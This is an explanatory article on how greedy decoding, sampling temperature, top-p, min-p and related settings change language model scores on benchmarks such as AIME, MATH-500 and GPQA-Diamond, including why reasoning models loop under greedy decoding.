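# Greedy decoding, beam search and sampling in language model benchmarks: effects on accuracy, reproducibility and prompt sensitivity

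## How a model's probabilities become a benchmark score

A large language model is a program that reads a text and computes the probability of each possible continuation. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score on it is usually the percentage it answers correctly. Researchers use these scores to compare models and to judge whether a new training method has worked.

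To turn a model's probabilities into a benchmark score, evaluators have to choose the wording around the question, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, and the way to extract a final answer from that text. Any of these choices can change the same model's score. For example, Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on a science benchmark, but the research group Epoch AI measured an average of 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not trace it further, because evaluators often do not publish their prompt or decoding settings.

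A decoding rule is the procedure that turns a model's probabilities into text. The simplest is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable continuation at every step. Evaluators have often chosen it because it involves no randomness, hoping for stable results. The main alternative is sampling, which draws each continuation at random according to the model's probabilities.

### From the question to a set of probabilities

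The evaluator first adds instructions to the question. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the exact wording used by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. For a multiple-choice chemistry question, the prompt starts with instructions to answer the question and to finish with a line in the form "Answer: A", followed by the question and four options lettered A to D. For competition mathematics, the prompt opens with "Solve the following math problem step by step" and asks for the result inside a LaTeX box, a typesetting command that software can find easily, then repeats that request after the problem. If the model is a chat model, software usually also adds a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and ends.

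A tokenizer then splits the prompt into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model takes as input and produces as output. A typical vocabulary contains roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

From the whole prompt the model computes one raw number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The network compresses everything it has read into a single list of a few thousand numbers, each token in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, and the logit is the inner product of the two (multiply them entry by entry and add up). Logits can be negative, and they do not sum to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

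$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is always about 2.72 times as probable.

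Suppose the vocabulary had just three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

The decoding rule then selects one token. Software appends it to the prompt, the model computes new logits for the longer text, and the cycle repeats, thousands of times for a long solution. Because each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, one different choice near the start can change the rest of the solution. This is how small disturbances can affect a benchmark score.

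### Greedy decoding, temperature, top-k and top-p

Greedy decoding selects

$$x_t = \arg\max_v \, p(v)$$

which in the example is always the first token. The choice is best for the next step only. A text built from the most probable token at each step need not be the most probable text, because a slightly less probable token now may open the way to much more probable ones later. Beam search tries to make up for this by keeping several partial texts at each step and returning the one with the best total score.

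Sampling usually starts by adjusting the probabilities, and the commonest adjustment is temperature. It divides every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ nothing changes. At $T = 0.5$ the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Low temperatures concentrate probability on the top tokens and high ones spread it out. As $T$ approaches 0 the first token's probability approaches 1, which is why people also call greedy decoding "temperature 0". (The formula itself breaks down there, since it would divide by zero. Software that accepts the setting simply switches to taking the largest logit.)

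Temperature cannot reduce any token's probability to zero, and although each unlikely token is negligible alone, the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them. By Aboulalaâ's rough calculation, if the implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, the chance of getting through 500 steps without drawing one is $0.97^{500}$, or about one in four million. After drawing an implausible token, the model has to continue from it.

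Two further settings remove this tail. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With $k = 2$ in the example, this leaves probabilities of 0.665 and 0.245. Dividing both by their sum, 0.910, gives 0.731 and 0.269.

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. It keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$:

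$$\sum_{v \in V^{(p)}} p(v) \ge p$$

and then rescales in the same way. With $p = 0.9$ the first token alone (0.665) falls short and the first two (0.910) are enough, so the result here is the same as with $k = 2$. On real text the two settings come apart. After "The capital of France is" nearly all the probability sits on one token, and a fixed $k$ of 40 would let in 39 poor candidates. At the start of a story hundreds of tokens may be reasonable, and the same $k$ would throw most of them away. The set that top-p keeps shrinks and grows with the model's certainty. Holtzman and colleagues found that it ranged from a single token to about a thousand. They designed it for open-ended writing with GPT-2, a model from 2019, so their evidence for its quality does not carry over automatically to mathematics.

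| Decoding rule | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 1, top-k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p = 0.9 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6, then top-p = 0.95 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 |

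Two programs with the same reported settings could behave differently if they apply those settings in a different order. Aboulalaâ describes the convention as temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. With a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8, the usual order raises the first token's probability to 0.867. That already exceeds 0.8, so top-p discards every other token and the first is always chosen. In the reverse order, top-p keeps two tokens, temperature then changes their probabilities to 0.881 and 0.119, and the second token is still chosen about one time in eight.

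The last step is to draw a token. One standard method lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and generates a random number in that range. At temperature 1, the first token covers 0 to 0.665 and the second covers 0.665 to 0.910, so a draw of 0.70 selects the second. At temperature 0.5, the first token covers 0 to 0.867, so the same draw selects the first. Another method, common on graphics processors because it needs no sorting, adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each $z_v/T$ and selects the token with the largest total. This gives exactly the same probabilities as the first method, and without the added random numbers it is the same as greedy decoding.

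In either case, the random numbers come from a generator that starts from a seed, an integer that the evaluator can fix. Changing the seed changes the draws and may well change the answer. The resulting variation between runs with the same prompt and model is called sampling noise.

Evaluators use different decoding rules. Artificial Analysis sets temperature 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, unless the developer recommends another value. Epoch AI uses the default temperature of each developer's interface. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings behind the published scores of 21 open models on the same mathematics test. Eleven used temperature 0.6, three used 0.7, one used 0.4, five used greedy decoding, and one had no stated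 temperature. Ranking these models by their published scores therefore also compares their decoding rules.

### From the text to a mark

Generation stops when the decoding rule selects a special end-of-text token, or when the output reaches a token limit and software cuts it off. The second case can lower a score for reasons that have little to do with ability. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and if it is cut off first, there is no answer to mark. In the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, lower limits reduced accuracy, and responses that came close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. The limits used for published scores also vary. Most of the 21 models had a limit of 32,768 tokens, but three had only about 3,000. Artificial Analysis allows ordinary models 16,384 tokens and reasoning models as many as their developers permit.

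If the text is complete, a script then extracts the answer. For multiple-choice questions, Artificial Analysis searches for the "Answer: A" pattern that the prompt asked for and, if that fails, tries eight looser patterns, such as a boxed letter or the words "answer is B". It takes the last match, since a model may correct itself. Epoch AI has been much stricter, giving no points for an answer in any form other than the required one. As a result, three models scored between 13% and 15% on a test with four options per question, where blind guessing gives 25%, so their scores reflected formatting more than knowledge of chemistry.

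Scoring mathematics answers takes one more step, because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 3/2 and 1.5. For its competition mathematics test, Artificial Analysis used an algebra program to put the two expressions being compared into a standard form, and a second language model as a backup judge.

Evaluators normally use a ready-made software package for all of this, and the packages differ in their templates, their answer extraction and the programs that run the model. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran two models through two packages with the same hardware, decoding settings and seeds. One model scored 26.6% in both. The other, s1.1-7B, scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other, a difference of only four answers out of 90 (30 problems with three seeds each).

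What remains is to average the marks. With one answer per question, accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. With sampling, one answer per question is a noisy measurement, so evaluators often draw several and average over all of them. For $Q$ questions and $n$ sampled answers to each,

$$\text{avg@}n = \frac{1}{Qn}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{q,i}$$

where $c_{q,i}$ is 1 if answer $i$ to question $q$ is correct and 0 otherwise. Many papers report the same quantity as "pass@1", averaged over $n$ runs. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ answers is right and is therefore usually higher. A model that solves every problem half the time has an avg@n of about 50%, while its pass@10 is close to 100%.

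DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, averaged over 64 runs for its R1 family of reasoning models, and other developers in the collection used between 1 and 64. Two models in the collection, s1.1-7B and s1.1-32B, are unusual in combining temperature 0 with 64 answers per question, 63 of which would be redundant if greedy decoding always returned the same text.

### Four benchmarks

Four tests come up again and again in research on decoding, three in mathematics and one in science.

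| Benchmark | Questions | Content | Form of the answer | Worth of one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | US competition for strong high-school students | whole number from 0 to 999 | 3.3 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry | one of four letters | 0.5 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | competition problems across several fields | number or expression | 0.2 points |
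| GSM8K (test set) | 1,319 | grade-school word problems | number | 0.08 points |

The 30 AIME problems make up the two 2024 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. GPQA-Diamond is the hardest part of a set of 448 questions that specialists wrote to be "Google-proof". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts answered 34% of the full set correctly after spending more than half an hour per question with full web access, while people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field answered 65% correctly. The Diamond part keeps the questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. MATH-500 contains 500 problems from the larger MATH dataset.

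As the last column of the table shows, a single changed answer on AIME 2024 moves the score of one run by 3.3 points, which is more than the improvement many papers claim. Moving the score that much on GSM8K takes 44 changed answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, illustrate the difference. Its runs averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and 84.9% on MATH-500 with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The MATH-500 results come from only three runs, compared with ten for AIME 2024, but the gap between the standard deviations is far too large for that to explain it.

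All four tests are too easy for the strongest models of 2026. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA-Diamond when the benchmark came out. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now leads with 96.3%, which is about seven wrong answers. Vals AI, another testing company, listed a best score of 95.45% on its *GPQA Diamond* results page on September 1, 2026, and then stopped running the test on new models.

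The mathematics tests reached their ceiling earlier. Vals AI's *AIME* benchmark closed in April 2026 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 98.13%. That figure must be an average over repeated runs, because a single run of 30 problems gives 96.7% for 29 correct answers and 100% for 30. The model directory There's An AI For That lists a best score of 93.4% on the 2024 papers alone, by OpenAI's o4 mini, and two models at 100% on the 2025 papers. It also marks GSM8K as saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be usefully compared on it.

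The top score on MATH-500 depends on who ran the test. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* ranks GPT-5 first with 99.4%, at its high reasoning setting. Vals AI's *MATH 500* gives GPT-5 96.0% and ranks Gemini 3 Pro first with 96.4%. The two GPT-5 results differ by 17 problems out of 500, which is several times the gap between the top models on either list. Differences in reasoning setting, prompts and answer matching may account for some of this.

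Evaluators have replaced these tests with harder ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) called GPQA-Diamond saturated and dropped it from its main index on September 4, but still runs it on new models. By November, the nine tests in the index included research-level physics problems, a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, and long tasks in which a model works with files and software.

The four older tests remain useful for studying decoding. Much of that research uses small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers can read these models' logits directly and set every detail of their decoding. A score of 28.7% on AIME 2024 also leaves plenty of room to rise or fall.

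### Determinism, reproducibility and robustness to wording

People who call greedy decoding "stable" may have any of three properties in mind, and a benchmark result can have one without the others.

A decoding rule is deterministic if its definition includes no random draw. Given logits 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens, greedy decoding always selects the first, whereas sampling at temperature 1 selects it about two times in three.

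Reproducibility means that a rerun gives the same result. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same models on five computer clusters with different graphics processors. The accuracy of one small model, OpenRS-1.5B, on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points between clusters, even though they averaged over several seeds. They used sampling, so part of that spread is probably sampling noise that the averaging did not remove. Greedy decoding can also give different results on different hardware, because the hardware can round the same calculation differently, and when two tokens have almost equal probability, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first. Sampling can be reproducible too, because it makes the same random draws again if the seed, software, machine and arithmetic are identical.

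A result is robust to wording if it stays the same when someone rephrases or reformats the prompt without changing what it asks. Hochlehnert and colleagues gave models the same mathematics problems in three formats: with a mathematical instruction inside the chat template, with the template only, and as the bare question. Models trained to follow instructions did best with both the instruction and the template, and consistently lost accuracy without the template. Rerunning any one format would not have revealed this difference. Greedy decoding does not prevent it either, because a new wording changes the logits and greedy decoding only selects the token with the largest one.

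## How greedy decoding and sampling settings change accuracy

Models that answer directly or after a short explanation usually score higher with greedy decoding than with sampling. But many open reasoning models score much lower with greedy decoding, because they get stuck repeating the same text and never reach an answer.

### Ordinary models usually do better with greedy decoding

The main evidence for greedy decoding comes from *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024). It tested seven instruction-tuned models: GPT-4-Turbo and six open models with 6 to 34 billion parameters. The models answered each question once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times with sampling at temperature 1 and top-p 1, settings that let a model pick even very unlikely tokens.

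The table shows results, in percent, on three benchmarks with fixed correct answers. MMLU-Redux contains 3,000 multiple-choice questions on 30 subjects, and HumanEval contains 164 programming tasks.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, sampled | MMLU-Redux, greedy | MMLU-Redux, sampled | HumanEval, greedy | HumanEval, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 | 83.8 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 89.6 | 84.1 |
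| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5 | 73.1 | 52.1 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9 | 81.0 | 65.5 | 64.3 | 55.5 | 36.4 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4 | 81.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 | 72.0 | 64.4 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 | 42.0 | 49.7 | 48.4 | 37.8 | 25.9 |

Greedy decoding scores higher than sampling in 20 of these 21 comparisons, or 19 if Qwen2-7B's greedy score on MMLU-Redux is 61.0, as another table in the paper reports. The gap is small on multiple-choice questions and large on programming, where sampling lowers Llama-3-8B's score by 26.7 points. Song and colleagues attribute the stability of multiple-choice scores to the narrow range of possible answers. A program has many more places where one badly sampled token can cause an error.

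The choice of decoding rule also changes how models rank. On GSM8K, Yi-1.5-34B leads with greedy decoding and GPT-4-Turbo leads with sampling, while Qwen2-7B falls from third place to fifth. Three of the 21 pairs formed by the seven models swap order. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings by subtracting the swapped pairs from the unchanged ones and dividing by the total, so it equals 1 when the rankings match completely. Here it is (18 − 3)/21 = 0.714, the lowest value among the six benchmarks for which Song and colleagues calculated it.

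Llama-3-8B was an exception on MMLU-Redux, where it did better with sampling, and nobody has explained why. Another exception was AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 open-ended requests, on which six of the seven models scored higher with sampling, though never by more than 2.4 points. The seventh, Mistral-7B, scored 15.4% with greedy decoding and 13.0% with sampling. Half of the requests just ask for information, and Song and colleagues suggest that sampling suits such simpler, open-ended tasks.

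All of this compares greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 and no truncation, which is a harsh version of sampling. Evaluators who sample on mathematics tests usually pick a lower temperature, and that recovers much of the loss. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, sampled 16 answers to each of 300 problems from the MATH dataset at two temperatures:

| Model | Accuracy at temperature 1 (%) | Accuracy at temperature 0.6 (%) |
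|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 30.3 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.3 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.1 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning switched off | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The weaker models gain 7 to 15 points from the lower temperature, and the two strongest gain less than 2. Lowering the temperature has little effect on a model that already puts nearly all its probability on one token at most steps.

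The smallest model in the table, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, scored 38.8% on MATH-500 at temperature 1, 51.5% at temperature 0.6, and higher still with greedy decoding. Fan doesn't report the greedy score, but the paper's other figures imply it is between 54.3% and 56.5%.

Fan then trained this model for 150 steps with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a checker accepted. The score at temperature 1 rose by 12.6 points, to 51.4%. At temperature 0.6 it rose by only 4.2 points, to 55.7%, which is about what the untrained model scored with greedy decoding. Someone who tested only at temperature 1 would therefore report three times the improvement of someone who tested only at 0.6. In Fan's reading, the training mostly concentrated probability on answers the model already favoured, and lowering the temperature does much the same thing without any training.

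### Reasoning models get stuck in loops

Favoring the most likely tokens can backfire with reasoning models. Under greedy decoding, many of them start repeating a passage partway through their chain of thought and never stop. Earlier models such as GPT-2 also produced repetitive text when they chose only likely tokens, which is partly why Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p sampling. Better training data and larger models had made the problem much less severe by the time Song and colleagues ran their tests.

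Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured looping in nine open reasoning models. For each model, they generated 20 responses to each of the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times.

Every model looped at low temperature and looped less as the temperature rose. Model size also made a big difference. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses at low temperature, compared with 37% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Several ordinary instruction-tuned models that Pipis and colleagues ran for comparison hardly looped.

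OpenThinker3-1.5B is a small "student" model trained on text written by a larger "teacher", QwQ-32B, a procedure called distillation. With greedy decoding, the student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, so greedy decoding can't be the whole cause. Pipis and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in what the student learned.

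Harder problems also produced more loops. Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems of each AIME exam by accuracy at temperature 0.8 and compared the five hardest with the five easiest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of its responses to the easy ones. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, but Phi-4-reasoning did not. This complicates model comparisons, because greedy decoding does the most harm on the problems that are supposed to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

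OpenThinker3-1.5B fell into one of the loops while working out the probability that a certain letter lands in the last of six two-letter words, after someone pairs up the letters A to L at random and sorts the results. It counted the possible pairings correctly, then derived over and over that each word is its pair of letters in sorted order, and finally wrote the same statement without end. Pipis and colleagues gave the teacher the text up to the start of the final loop and had it continue, also with greedy decoding. The teacher didn't loop and got much further with the problem.

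### Two ways a loop can start

Pipis and colleagues describe two mechanisms, the first of which they call risk aversion. Suppose that at one point in a solution the teacher takes the next useful step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. The useful step is harder to learn than the restatement because it differs from problem to problem. If the student can't identify which of five candidate steps is the useful one, the best it can do in training is to spread the 0.7 evenly over all five, or 0.14 each.

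In general, if the teacher restates with probability $p$ and the student can't distinguish $n$ candidate steps, the student's probabilities end up as

$$P(\text{restate}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each candidate step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, restating has probability 0.3 and each candidate step has 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore restates, even though the student assigns 70% of its probability to moving forward. After restating, the options and their probabilities are much the same, so greedy decoding restates again.

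To check that this happens in real networks, Pipis and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on an artificial path-finding task. The goal is to get from a start, through a hub with several spokes, to the end of one particular spoke. In the training examples, the path left the hub along the correct spoke with probability 0.7 and went back to the start with probability 0.3. With five long spokes, the trained networks repeatedly returned to the start at low temperature.

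The numbers above also show how temperature helps. Applying the temperature formula to one option at 0.3 and five at 0.14, the chance of going back is:

| Temperature | Chance of going back |
|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 30% |

Even at 0.2 the network eventually gets away from the hub, and at 0.5 it usually does so within a few tries.

The second mechanism can occur even when no step is difficult. Suppose several useful next steps are equally good and the teacher gives them equal probability. Small errors in the student's estimates will put one step slightly ahead. If a similar situation comes up later in the same solution, the errors tend to favour the same step, so greedy decoding selects it again. Sampling would vary among the good steps, because their probabilities are nearly equal. Pipis and colleagues saw something like this in another AIME solution,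 where OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake about divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction, started over, and made the same mistake several more times.

Either kind of loop then strengthens itself. The repeated text becomes part of the input, and a model that has just read the same sentence ten times gives a higher probability to an eleventh. (Strictly speaking, the input is never the same twice, since it keeps growing. In principle that could break the loop. In practice the rising probability keeps it going.)

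Raising the temperature removes most loops but leaves the student's probabilities as wrong as before. In the path-finding task, a random draw gets the network off the hub but doesn't help it choose the correct spoke, and in the basic version accuracy stayed close to chance at every positive temperature tested. On AIME, the OpenThinker3 students largely stopped looping at high temperature but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Long responses cost money and can run into the token limit. Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap and argue for fixing the errors during training.

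Evaluators can also combine greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely and so seems a more direct remedy for loops. The penalty can lower accuracy in mathematics, where a solution has to keep repeating the numbers in the question. When Song and colleagues varied the penalty for Llama-3-8B, accuracy on GSM8K was highest at a value that slightly encourages repetition, and it fell as the penalty increased. They didn't test a model that loops, so a mild penalty may still help one.

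### What looping costs in accuracy

Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, give the fullest comparison of scores. They were studying how to choose training problems, and ran all their models on six mathematics tests under two decoding rules: once with greedy decoding, and four times per problem with temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. These are the results in percent for their two starting models, before any further training:

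| Test | R1-Distill-1.5B, greedy | R1-Distill-1.5B, sampled | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, greedy | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (150 of the problems) | 67.2 | 83.1 | 40.6 | 33.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 26.7 | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 47.5 | 66.9 | 37.5 | 29.4 |
| Gaokao | 58.0 | 73.0 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Minerva Math | 17.6 | 27.8 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 | 44.3 | 23.9 | 21.3 |
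| Average | 38.7 | 53.6 | 22.8 | 19.9 |

R1-Distill-1.5B, the reasoning model, loses about 15 points on average with greedy decoding and half its score on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which doesn't write long chains of thought, gains about 3 points.

The two models differ in the same way after training. Jiang and colleagues trained many copies of both models on different selections of problems. For Qwen2.5-Math, the greedy and sampled averages differed by at most 1.7 points, and greedy decoding was usually slightly ahead. For R1-Distill, they report that greedy decoding was 12 to 18 points behind sampling, but their table also has a gap of 10.5 points for the copies trained on all the data.

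Part of that gap comes from different token limits. For R1-Distill, Jiang and colleagues allowed sampled answers 32,768 tokens and greedy answers only 12,288. A looping answer fails under either limit, but a correct solution of 20,000 tokens would fail only under the greedy limit. Greedy decoding alone therefore probably reduces accuracy by less than the table shows.

Greedy decoding also made the R1-Distill results much noisier, although it involves no random draw. Jiang and colleagues repeated most of the training with four seeds. The standard deviation of the average score between those runs was 0.4 to 1.7 points with sampling and 2.0 to 9.6 points with greedy decoding. Small differences between the trained copies presumably determined which problems ended in a loop. With the larger of two training sets, four methods of choosing problems scored almost the same with sampling (56.8% to 57.3%)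 but ranged from 39.3% to 45.1% with greedy decoding, and Jiang and colleagues' own method dropped from first to third. A reader who saw only the greedy scores might mistake these gaps for real differences between the methods.

Fan also found that R1-Distill-1.5B scored lower with greedy decoding (61.7%) than at temperature 0.6 (73.3%) on the 300 MATH problems. The model hit the token limit in 92% of its greedy failures.

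Fan cut the unfinished solutions at various points and forced the model to answer there, and 54.8% of them gave the correct answer at one of the cuts. That is roughly 58 of the 300 problems, enough to raise the greedy score to about 81%. This is an upper limit, because an evaluator wouldn't know in advance where to cut. Still, it suggests that the greedy score was low more because the model failed to stop than because it was bad at mathematics.

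### Why two papers disagree about Qwen2.5-Math

Fan also tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and 63% of its greedy responses fell into loops. The model scored 12.7% with greedy decoding and 31.5% at temperature 0.6. These scores contradict the table above, since greedy decoding was slightly better for this model in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

Training explains some of this difference. The agreement within 1.7 points is for copies already trained with reinforcement learning, while Fan's 12.7% is for the untrained model. In Fan's experiments, 25 steps of training raised the greedy score on MATH-500 from 9.4% to 63.4%. Much of that gain came from changes to the first tokens of the response, as the model no longer began by repeating the problem. Jiang and colleagues' trained copies scored 64% to 71% with greedy decoding on their share of MATH-500, so the two papers roughly agree once the model has had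 some training.

The untrained model's scores are harder to reconcile. With greedy decoding, it scores 40.6% on MATH-500 in one paper and 9.4% in the other. Jiang and colleagues used only 150 of the 500 problems, but that can't account for a 31-point difference.

The most likely cause is the prompt. Jiang and colleagues put each problem into the model's chat template, with an instruction to reason first and then give the answer in a box. Fan gives no template for this model. The sampled scores support this explanation because they hardly differ, at 33.5% in one paper and 31.5% in the other, on different selections of MATH problems. If a prompt made repeating the question the most probable opening, it would ruin nearly every greedy response, while sampling would often draw a different opening and continue from there. Nobody can test this directly without Fan's template.

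The token limit probably matters less. Jiang and colleagues allowed this model only 2,688 tokens but still reported the higher greedy score. With a larger limit, a looping response would only repeat itself more.

### Temperature, top-p and min-p

Within the usual range, temperature hardly affects accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Song and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and found little change on MMLU-Redux between 0 and 1, in line with an earlier study of multiple-choice tests. At 1.5, the model could barely solve GSM8K or HumanEval problems but still performed fairly well on open-ended requests.

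Truncation can limit the loss of accuracy at high temperatures, though there is some dispute about which kind does this best. Top-p becomes less effective as the temperature rises, because the probabilities flatten and it has to include more tokens to reach the same total probability, including tokens it was meant to exclude.

Min-p sampling, introduced in 2024, keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. In the previous section's three-token example, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, a fraction of 0.2 puts the cut-off at 0.133 and removes the third token. When probability is spread more evenly across tokens, the top probability is lower, so the cut-off falls and min-p keeps more tokens.

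Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, object that min-p still needs someone to choose the fraction, and that it looks at only one probability out of the whole vocabulary. Their alternative calculates the cut-off from all of them:

$$L = \sum_v p(v)^2$$

The cut-off is the probability that two independent draws give the same token. In the example it is 0.442 + 0.060 + 0.008 = 0.510, so the method keeps only the first token and acts like greedy decoding. At temperature 2, the three probabilities become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186 and the cut-off falls to 0.385, so the method still keeps only the first token. Top-p at 0.9 would keep all three at this temperature.

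Tan and colleagues compared these methods at temperatures from 0.5 to 2 on GPQA and GSM8K, and summarised each one by the area under its curve of accuracy against temperature. After scaling, that amounts to an average accuracy over the whole range, shown here in percent:

| Model and test | Top-p | Min-p | p-less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GPQA | 17.2 | 24.3 | 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B, GPQA | 17.2 | 21.2 | 23.9 |
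| Llama-3-70B, GPQA | 32.0 | 37.7 | 38.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 21.0 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 43.8 | 52.3 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 87.0 | 92.4 | 93.2 |

Min-p scores higher than top-p in every row, and p-less usually scores slightly higher than min-p. The two smaller models' GPQA scores barely measure scientific knowledge, because guessing among four options would give 25%. A score of 17.2% means that many responses contained no usable answer.

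These averages are a poor guide to ordinary benchmark settings. Two thirds of the temperature range is above 1, where top-p breaks down, and evaluators seldom use temperatures that high. Tan and colleagues invented one of the methods, so they have an interest in the outcome. They describe their method only as "competitive" on the two smaller models at temperatures below 1. Their results are good evidence that top-p fails at temperature 2, but they don't show whether min-p or p-less would improve a score at temperature 0.6.

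### Settings that developers recommend or enforce

According to Pipis and colleagues, most developers of open reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping, for example on the download pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. That fits the published scores that Hochlehnert and colleagues collected, where 0.6 was the most common temperature.

Evaluators can no longer choose the sampling settings for several hosted models, which people can use only through a company's servers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any request with a non-default temperature or top-p, according to LiteLLM, whose software forwards requests to many companies' models. The model also rejects requests to turn off its thinking, according to Anthropic's migration guide, so evaluators can't switch to a non-thinking mode instead.

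Services differ in how they handle a temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, says that the model no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k and that these settings "will be ignored". On Amazon's Bedrock service, the same model returned the error "temperature is deprecated for this model", which a user quotes in *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*. The error is more useful, because an evaluator who sends temperature 0 through OpenRouter gets an answer as usual and may well report it as greedy decoding.

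OpenAI's rules on sampling settings have varied from model to model. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user quotes an error message saying that the model accepts only the default temperature of 1. A table compiled by users in another thread there, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, shows that reasoning models generally accept no sampling settings, but that GPT-5.2 accepts temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none". OpenAI's guide to the newer GPT-6.1 Sol says that this model doesn't support "none". If GPT-6.1 Sol also accepts temperature only at that setting, nobody outside OpenAI can run it with greedy decoding.

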